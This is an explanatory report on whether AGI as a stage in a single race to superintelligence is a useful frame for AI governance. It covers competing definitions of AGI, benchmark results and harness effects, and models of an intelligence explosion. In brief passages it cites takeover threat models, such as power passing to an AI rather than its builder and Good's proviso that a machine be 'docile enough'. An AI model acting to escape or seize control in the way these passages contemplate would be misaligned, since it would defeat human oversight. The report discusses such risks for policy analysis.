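# Is AGI as a stage in a single race to superintelligence a useful frame for governance?

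## What does it mean to treat AGI as a stage in one race?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that is about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every cognitive domain. Many developers and some governments describe AI progress as a single race through AGI to superintelligence, with a prize for whoever arrives first. This report calls that description the race frame. It matters because people who write AI laws, negotiate treaties, license chip exports or sign contracts with AI companies often reason from it, and the right decisions would be different if it is wrong.

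The best-known definition of AGI is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must act largely on their own and do better than people at paid work. Google DeepMind's definition is less demanding and requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that did office work exactly as well as a competent clerk would meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares both definitions with Microsoft's and concludes that there is no agreed definition. A loose sense of the term is enough for general discussion, but when a pledge or contract depends on it, the difference could be worth billions.

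A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have one if it could disable its rivals' weapons and stop them from rebuilding. A company with a better product and a year's head start has only an ordinary advantage, because its competitors can still catch up.

### From Good to the General Assembly

The oldest part of this picture comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In Good (1962), human-level intelligence is one stage in a sequence of machines, and going beyond it costs relatively little more. Engineers would start with a machine that had only a lizard's potential for intelligence and then, for a far larger sum, build one that had a baby's. After that, "a further small percentage increase in cost" would produce one with the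 potential of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and an "explosive development in science" would begin.

Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good gave the argument without the ladder. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, at rising speed. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit that proviso, but it appears in the text on Bookmate, an e-book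 service. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong, but he did not describe a race to build it in these passages.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added rivalry between projects to the argument. He asked how long the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would take, and what the answer would mean for whoever was ahead. If it takes decades, the followers have time to copy, spy and catch up. If it takes days, a project with a lead of a few months may finish before the runner-up has properly started, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom did not treat a fast passage as certain, and a slow one removes much of the reason to expect a single winner.

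Politicians and investors adopted parts of this view, but not always the same parts. On 21 January 2025, Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $100 billion on AI infrastructure immediately and $500 billion over four years. "I think AGI is coming very, very soon", Son said, according to Fortune's (2025) transcription, but "that's not the goal". He said artificial superintelligence would come next and solve problems that nobody had thought could be solved. Son's remark treats AGI as a stage before superintelligence but doesn't mention a rival.

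Six months later the US government published nearly the reverse. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which carries the heading "Winning the Race", begins by declaring that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its three signatories compare this with the space race. But the official American race, at least as the plan sets it out, does not include AGI as a stage. The signatories write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. They identify the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, and want to export whole packages of American chips, models and applications to allies. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, criticised the plan as "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. This omission matters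 in practice because agencies have been carrying the plan out. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on a majority of its 103 recommendations, with delivery on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports still under way.

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". He also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and refused to "stifle growth" of something he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to the Reuters report in The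 Straits Times, *Trump at UN* (2026). No other head of government has described AI so plainly as a race, but Trump's version has no stages. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a future system far beyond people, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including what is already on sale, so no stages lead up to it. The leaders who spoke after him kept the old term (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

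### The five claims

Son, the plan's signatories and Trump can all sound as if they are describing one thing. They are drawing on a bundle of five claims:

1. AGI is a distinct point, which AI systems reach at some recognisable time.
2. Superintelligence soon follows.
3. Everyone is on one track, so that it makes sense to ask who is ahead.
4. The first to arrive wins lastingly.
5. Governance should be keyed to that point: rules, pledges or spending should change when AGI arrives or comes near.

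Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false. For example, AGI could be a distinct point with no explosion after it. Researchers might agree on the month in which an AI system first matched people across the board, then see ten years of steady, unspectacular gains because experiments still take time and chips still cost money.

An intelligence explosion without a distinct point at which AGI arrives is just as easy to imagine, and perhaps more likely. Good's argument depends only on a machine's ability to design machines. AI ability is uneven (researchers call this jaggedness), far above people at some tasks and below them at others. A system that was superb at AI research but poor at running a kitchen or settling a quarrel could start the feedback loop while people still disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

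A race toward a single goal does not necessarily give the winner a lasting advantage. Computer scientists spent decades trying to build a machine that could beat the world chess champion, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997 by defeating Garry Kasparov. IBM then retired the machine. Within ten years a program on an ordinary PC had beaten a later champion, and being first had given IBM no control over the field. Chess programs do not design weapons or their own successors, so the example proves nothing about AGI. But it does show that evidence that developers are racing toward the same goal is not evidence that the winner will keep its advantage.

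A lasting win does not require AGI. If the plan's signatories are right, a country with AI not much better than today's could lock in its lead through chips, standards and customers. They seem less sure how long a lead in the models themselves would last. Elsewhere, they describe the risks in American frontier models as "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future".

Legislatures could attach duties to AGI as a convenient threshold even if AI capabilities increase gradually. Laws often draw lines across gradual change. People change little on the day they turn eighteen, yet the age of majority works tolerably well. But AGI could also turn out to be real, sudden and dangerous and still make a bad trigger (an event that a rule, pledge or contract names as the moment when duties or rights change), because nobody could certify that it had arrived until it was too late.

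The claims support each other. Bostrom's point, for example, was that a fast transition to superintelligence makes a lasting win more likely. But the first four are claims of fact, while the last is advice, and a policy that needs all four to be true is much riskier than one that needs only one. Someone who gave each of the four a 70% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all four at about 24%. Because some of the claims support others, the right figure is probably higher, though it can't exceed 70%.

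### Who accepts which claims

Four well-known positions combine them differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI is close, that automated AI research would turn it into superintelligence, and that the United States must get there before China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which the AEI commentary offers as a sample of the discussion missing from the White House plan, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should stop short of AGI and build controllable tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to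 electricity or the internet, whose effects came through diffusion, the slow spread of a technology into use across firms, sectors and countries.

| | AGI is a distinct point | Superintelligence soon follows | Everyone is on one track | The first to arrive wins lastingly | Governance should be keyed to that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, roughly: AI that can do an AI researcher's job | Yes, once AI automates AI research | Yes, with the US and China as the main contenders | Yes, by military superiority | Yes: a government-led project as AGI nears |
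| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Not central; they watch for AI that runs AI research by itself | It could, through that loop | Partly: states also compete over chips and military use | It could, but rivals would sabotage the attempt | No: deterrence aimed at destabilising projects |
| Aguirre | Yes: high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Probably | No: tool AI is another road, open to anyone | No: power passes to the AI, not to its builder | Yes: stop before it, using limits on computation |
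| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | No | No: each sector adopts AI at its own speed | No: the benefit depends on diffusion | No: resilience, and rules for particular uses |

Only Aschenbrenner accepts all the claims. Aguirre's row is the most instructive because he firmly believes that AGI is a line but rejects the race toward it. Anyone who goes from "AGI is the point that matters" to "so we had better get there first" has added two claims that Aguirre denies.

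### The decisions, and four tests

Different decisions depend on different parts of the bundle. Release rules, which set what a developer must show before people may use a new model, depend mostly on what that model can do. The race matters to them only because of what might be lost by delay. It matters much more directly to pauses and treaties. Borenstein reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" at the same session where Trump rejected "a globalist scheme" for AI. A pause helps whoever cheats if the first to arrive gains a lasting lead, but if no lead lasts, the main loss is some months of benefits.

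Export controls on chips look best if what matters is who is ahead at one particular moment. If what matters is whose technology the world ends up using, selling chips looks better. The White House plan tries to do both, with controls for adversaries and sales for allies. A national project, in which a government gathers talent and computing power into one effort to build AGI, justifies its expense and danger only if nearly every claim in the race frame holds. Contracts need much less. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into their partnership, and leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss defined it as $100 billion in profit. The two companies and a court could apply that definition, though it is an odd way to define intelligence.

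Whether the frame is useful is therefore a separate question from whether it is true. The London Underground map, for example, shows distances inaccurately but is very good for working out where to change trains. A useful frame for governance should pass four tests.

If AGI is a stage in a race, the term should refer to a real change in the world, one that would occur even if nobody had coined the term. The space race had such changes, since anyone could see a satellite in orbit or a man on the Moon. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott doubts that AI has an equivalent and suspects that AGI will be "more of a gradual realization than a definitive milestone".

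People should also be able to observe that change in time to act on it, not just date it afterwards. A company can halt a release in a day, but a legislature needs months and a treaty usually takes years.

To be useful for governance, the frame should lead officials to better choices than its rivals do. Officials could instead watch for specific dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattack, or follow Narayanan and Kapoor and focus on how AI spreads. A crude frame can still be useful if the alternatives are cruder, so showing that AGI is a vague idea is not enough to reject the frame.

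Finally, a useful frame should do no harm when people believe it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "poorly defined, fuzzy concept" that nevertheless influences policy. They say promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate and the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 (the Senate later removed it). Fletcher and Khan argue more narrowly that the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract changes what both companies want even when the technology stays the same, and may reward them for delay or for keeping the term vague. This last test can conflict with the first, because a government that correctly believed it was in a race might, by acting on that belief, push its rivals into taking risks they would otherwise have avoided.

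## Is there a recognisable point at which AI becomes AGI?

*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) disputes the common comparison between the arrival of AGI and the first atomic explosion. The bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project, they say, because everyone could see whether it worked and because it changed a war and then world politics almost at once. They think neither will be true of AGI. In their view, no level of ability has any special significance, so nobody could observe the moment when AI became AGI, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give governments nothing to act on.

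The researchers who spread the term "AGI" were naming a research programme, which doesn't need an arrival date. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how a group planning a book in 2001 wanted a title that would recall the field's original ambition, since by then "artificial intelligence" covered chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A few years afterwards the group learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in an article about automated weapons, but hardly anyone had noticed.

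Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. Narayanan and Kapoor sort them by whether applying them means examining the system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in tests. They find a serious flaw in each kind.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this definition to most others because they care about impact. But they object that it describes the state of the world, so nobody can check whether a system meets it by testing the system in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't. Nobody would know that a system had met the definition until firms had spent years deploying it.

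Definitions of AGI based on internal workings require a system to understand causes, reason, plan and learn new skills as people do. Researchers can't observe these processes directly, so they test behaviour instead, and engineers keep building systems that pass the tests without having those processes. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation.

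Definitions of AGI based on test performance are by far the most common. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by how well a system answers exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. But developers aim at the tests, and end up with systems that pass them but are not much use for anything else.

These flaws aren't equally bad for governance. An official who waits for proof of impact will always act late, and one who waits for agreement about machine understanding may never act. Test-makers can at least reduce the third problem by keeping questions secret and writing new ones. If there is a recognisable point, somebody will probably find it with a test.

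### An attempt to measure it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) offers the most thorough candidate, defining AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors come from more than one camp. They include Dan Hendrycks, who is also first author on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's most persistent sceptics.

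Hendrycks and colleagues turned the sentence into a measurement using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each containing many narrow ones. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the marks, and adapted tasks from the tests psychologists give to people. A score of 100% means AGI. They then scored two OpenAI models.

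| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0% | 7% |
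| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Compare strings of digits quickly | 3% | 3% |
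| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The most informative score is GPT-5's zero for storing new memories. A person who forgot each day's work overnight might still pass a calculus exam, but would struggle to keep most jobs.

The weights are arbitrary: recognising speech counts for 4%, for example, and deductive reasoning for 2%. But because only a system with full marks counts as AGI, changing the weights wouldn't change which systems qualify, only how close the others appear. A score of 57% means that a system has earned a little over half the marks under this scheme, but it gives little indication of how long developers will take to reach AGI.

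Adding up the abilities also assumes that they belong together. This is reasonable for people, because somebody who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting this literature, although it contains a definition. GPT-5's scores suggest that the definition would be awkward to apply to AI. Its full marks in mathematics were no guide to its memory, whereas a schoolchild's would be a fairly good one.

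Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and don't offer the score as a predictor of automation or economic effect. They supply no fixed set of questions. Instead, anyone may assess a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes the definition hard to game, but it also leaves nobody in particular responsible for keeping the scores up to date. In August 2026 their website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other groups continue to propose their own schemes. Fortune (2026) described a new one from Google DeepMind as only the latest in a series.

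### Has AI already passed it?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, think that AGI is already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, they say the evidence is clear. According to Johnson's account for the university, they reason that we credit individual people with general intelligence, so the standard should be one that an individual can meet. No individual knows everything, masters every task or avoids mistakes, so AGI doesn't require any of these. It also need not work like a brain or be superintelligent.

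They consider three levels of evidence instead of a single test. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving across several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that current models have reached the first two levels and that hardly any human reaches the third. They answer the objection that language models invent facts by noting that people have false memories, and the objection that the models lack bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

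The appeal to consistency is hard to dismiss, but it is too lenient on the models in one respect. Although no person can do everything, nearly every person can learn something and still know it the next day. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what the term means. AGI used to require flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they see no sign that anyone has met that standard. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers train for them. They also warn against inferring how a system works from its results. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and the birds could do this with new photographs too, yet few would credit a pigeon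 with the abstract idea of a person.

The best example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. That should worry anyone who relies on such ratings, whatever they think intelligence is. But this is a difference in behaviour, so a better test could detect it. The example therefore lends less support than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suppose to the view that behaviour is the wrong basis for judging intelligence.

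The reply's description of AI's mathematical successes has also dated quickly. It treats them as isolated results on sometimes obscure problems, achieved by recombining known techniques. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution by one of its internal models to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) counts this as evidence about what OpenAI is building.

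In *AI and the human mind*, also published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two comparable black boxes. Vannacci argues that engineers know in principle how the models work, by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. It is difficult to see how any machine could pass this test, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour, and a completed neuroscience would presumably do the same for ours. The test also has a drawback for governance, since a system could run a country's power grid or attack it without ever qualifying as AGI.

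The philosopher's blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the question more than the answer, because Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as though they were the same. It answers yes in one sense and no in another, which seems about right. Experiments can help with the part of the disagreement about what models can do in unfamiliar settings, but much of it is about what to call a system whose abilities nobody disputes.

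### Four verdicts on one model

OpenAI declared an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which is attached to the field's conference and journal, noted that neither company's statement included a definition or a test, so it compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's day. The comparison is incomplete because it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's own test, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the other proposed dimensions.

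Four of the available standards are enough to show the problem.

Astra is AGI by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but so were the models on sale in February. By that standard, AGI arrived before September 2026.

Astra has not been shown to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The company reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A 50% success rate is often good enough for a research group, which can run the job again, but not for a payroll department. None of these numbers measures whether Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's original complaint about the definition.

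Astra very probably falls short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. They have not scored it, but the consultancy Forrester, which otherwise rates the model highly, says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". If so, Astra would still score at or near zero for storing long-term memories, and its total would be about 90% even with full marks for everything else. Forrester nonetheless concludes that AGI is here, because its own definition, from August 2025, sets a lower bar for learning.

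ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet helped to create, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human baseline, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in the spring of 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Semafor presented the test as an alarm that would sound when true AGI arrived.

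The alarm sounded within about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with one built on OpenAI's own features. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The OpenAI-based harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. With it, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

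TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the OpenAI harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. The extra memory in the OpenAI harness raised the score more than extra reasoning did.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and on that view 62.7% is a fail. But human players keep their train of thought between moves, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The foundation now publishes both scores. It says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. When it launched the test, it also warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

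TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on the same test to clearing every level. A model that falls short of a threshold at release can therefore cross it months later because a third party has written better software around it. Any rule that depends on crossing the threshold would have to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its harness, and someone would have to keep checking whether the threshold had been crossed.

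### Why jaggedness removes the finish line

Definitions of AGI put its arrival at such different dates because AI's abilities are so uneven. If AI improved at everything together, it would pass a strict test within a few months of a lenient one, and few people would argue about the difference. But machines overtook people at arithmetic generations ago, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that AI matched an educated adult at reading and writing in 2025 and had not yet begun to do so at storing memories.

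Setting a single date for AGI requires a rule for combining the separate dates at which AI matches people at each ability. Averaging them gives a date somewhere in the middle, when the system still has gaps that would disqualify it from ordinary jobs. If every ability is required, as it is for Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI arrives only with the slowest one, and by then the system will be far beyond people at most of the others. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics on their scale, so a model that also solved the Navier–Stokes problem would score no higher.

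There may never be a system that is merely about as good as a person, which is a problem for the idea of AGI as a stage before superintelligence. AI systems may remain better than people at some things and worse at others until the last weakness goes, and by then they would be much closer to superintelligence than to a competent colleague. Tests for AGI raise the same problem. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks, and treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed even one, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Forrester complains that several of the ten describe superintelligence. Both sides may well be right, because a test hard enough to catch every weakness will tend to be too hard for most people.

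The gaps also don't close steadily from one model to the next. TNW reports that in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra invented far fewer facts than its predecessor and did better at long pieces of knowledge work, but did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, on banking support and on scientific programming. Its overall index score didn't change. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model released in the autumn, at 94.5% on the first version of the foundation's test, 78.1% on the second and 5.81% on the third. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100% on the third version.

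AI can fail in stranger ways outside the laboratory. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco managed by an AI that fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age he was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this should not reassure governments, because a system's failure at a childish task has little bearing on its skill at finding holes in a bank's software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow, but they agree with many who expect fast effects that these will begin well before AI matches people in every respect.

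### Clear from afar, vague close up

Evidence may never settle where some concepts apply. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested". Terms such as "art" and "democracy" both describe a thing and praise it, so competent speakers keep disagreeing about what counts. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI is similar, without insisting that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. Calling a system generally intelligent is partly a way of ranking it, and people rank by different criteria, such as results, ease of learning or usefulness to an employer. More capable models will not by themselves settle which criteria should count.

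Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on breadth of capability, psychological profile or efficiency of learning did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without proof that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. Astra's four verdicts, a year later and with a far more capable model, follow a similar pattern, which gives the result some support.

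In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied to doubts of this kind by arguing that a destination can be clear from afar and vague close up. A passenger flying from Lagos to Paris knows where the plane is going, even if Parisians disagree about which suburbs count as Paris. Likewise, AI can be moving towards AGI even if people disagree about which systems along the way qualify. Nobody in 2015 thought that AGI had arrived, and very few people would deny the name to a system that outdid every living person at every mental task.

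If reaching AGI is like entering Paris through its suburbs, as in Irving's picture, we should expect people to disagree about whether AI has arrived when it is near the threshold. Huxiu argues that the dispute would have died down if AI had really crossed the threshold, but the dispute is only weak evidence that AGI is still to come. It is slightly better evidence that AI is close to the threshold, whether before or past it.

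If Aguilera Briones is right, people will still be arguing about whether AI is AGI when it exceeds them at everything, whereas Irving expects the argument to fade as AI's last weaknesses disappear. Irving's prediction looks likelier for most people, who will lose interest in the label once that happens. It will probably fail for those who define AGI by inner workings, since no performance would meet Vannacci's standard. Even inside OpenAI, the term seems to be losing importance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that his colleagues talk more about a continuous ramp, Information Age reports.

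Rule-makers need to know how much time passes between the first serious claim of AGI and the last serious doubt. If it were only a few weeks, they could treat AGI as a date. But a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an OpenAI model as early as 2023, and at the end of 2026 the doubts are still serious. The period of uncertainty has already lasted more than three years, which is long enough to draft a law or negotiate a treaty within it, and far too long for a clause that has to take effect on a particular day.

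## Would reaching AGI change anything suddenly?

AGI could bring a sudden change even if it were impossible to say exactly when it was reached. The best argument that it would is based on a calculation about the work left for people.

If AI learns to do nine hours of a ten-hour job instantly, a person still has to work the tenth hour, so the job can go at most ten times as fast as before. If AI takes over 99% of the hours, the limit is 100 times. In general, the speed-up can't exceed one divided by the share of the old hours that people still have to work. At 100% automation that share is zero and the limit disappears. The job then takes as long as the machines take, and anyone who wants more done can run more machines. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains.

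Under this rule, steady progress in AI can lead to sudden gains in speed. If AI takes over another ten percentage points of a job each year, the job can be done at most twice as fast after five years and at most ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, the limit disappears. AGI would then be a real threshold, because it is the point at which AI can do the last of the work. A system that could do 99% of the work would score almost as well as AGI on a test but be far less useful.

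The threshold would be less sharp than the arithmetic implies, even though the arithmetic is right. Firms don't have to wait until AI does the last hour as well as a person. If a human editor improves a manuscript slightly but makes it take a hundred times as long, many publishers will skip the editor, and they will do so at different times. A firm can also keep people in a job that no longer needs them. If a rule required human approval of certain steps, and approval took 1% of the old hours, the speed-up could not exceed 100 times. Such a rule would barely slow work while AI was weak but would slow it greatly once AI could do everything else, so the pressure to drop the rule would be greatest when AI was most capable.

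### When the job is AI research

AI research, unlike most jobs, could speed itself up, and Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback. A simple model shows when the feedback would lead to an explosion and when it would fade.

Software quality here means the amount of useful work that developers get from a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that the research done each month rises in proportion to quality. Let r be the number of times quality doubles each time total research to date doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of quality needs about 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, because the easier ideas have already been found. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before and takes twice as long. In general, each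 doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 500 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better. With r at 2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that quality would become infinite before the end of the second year. That can't happen, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth.

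Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated it at a little below 1 for a chess program. These estimates come from periods when people did the research, and r would presumably fall as software approached whatever limits it has. So current estimates can't rule out either an explosion or a fizzle.

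The main objection to the model is that it treats research as pure thought. AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips, and chips have to be made in factories. Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally, so that with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the thinking yields only 1.41 times as much research. Then r has to exceed 2, rather than 1, before the doublings get shorter. Some estimates of r already partly allow for this. If research needs thinking and computing power in fixed proportions, extra thinking adds nothing once all the chips are in use.

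In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which is closer to the truth. In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily substitute thinking for computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the models that experiments have to imitate, they could not. The disagreement is about whether small experiments teach researchers enough about large models, which four companies' past spending can't settle.

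### Has the loop started?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews there.

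Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared how fast Anthropic's composite score of many benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. The main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

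That interval makes the result look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary year afterwards look fast.

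An acceleration also needn't come from AI, since a good invention can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic by October, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

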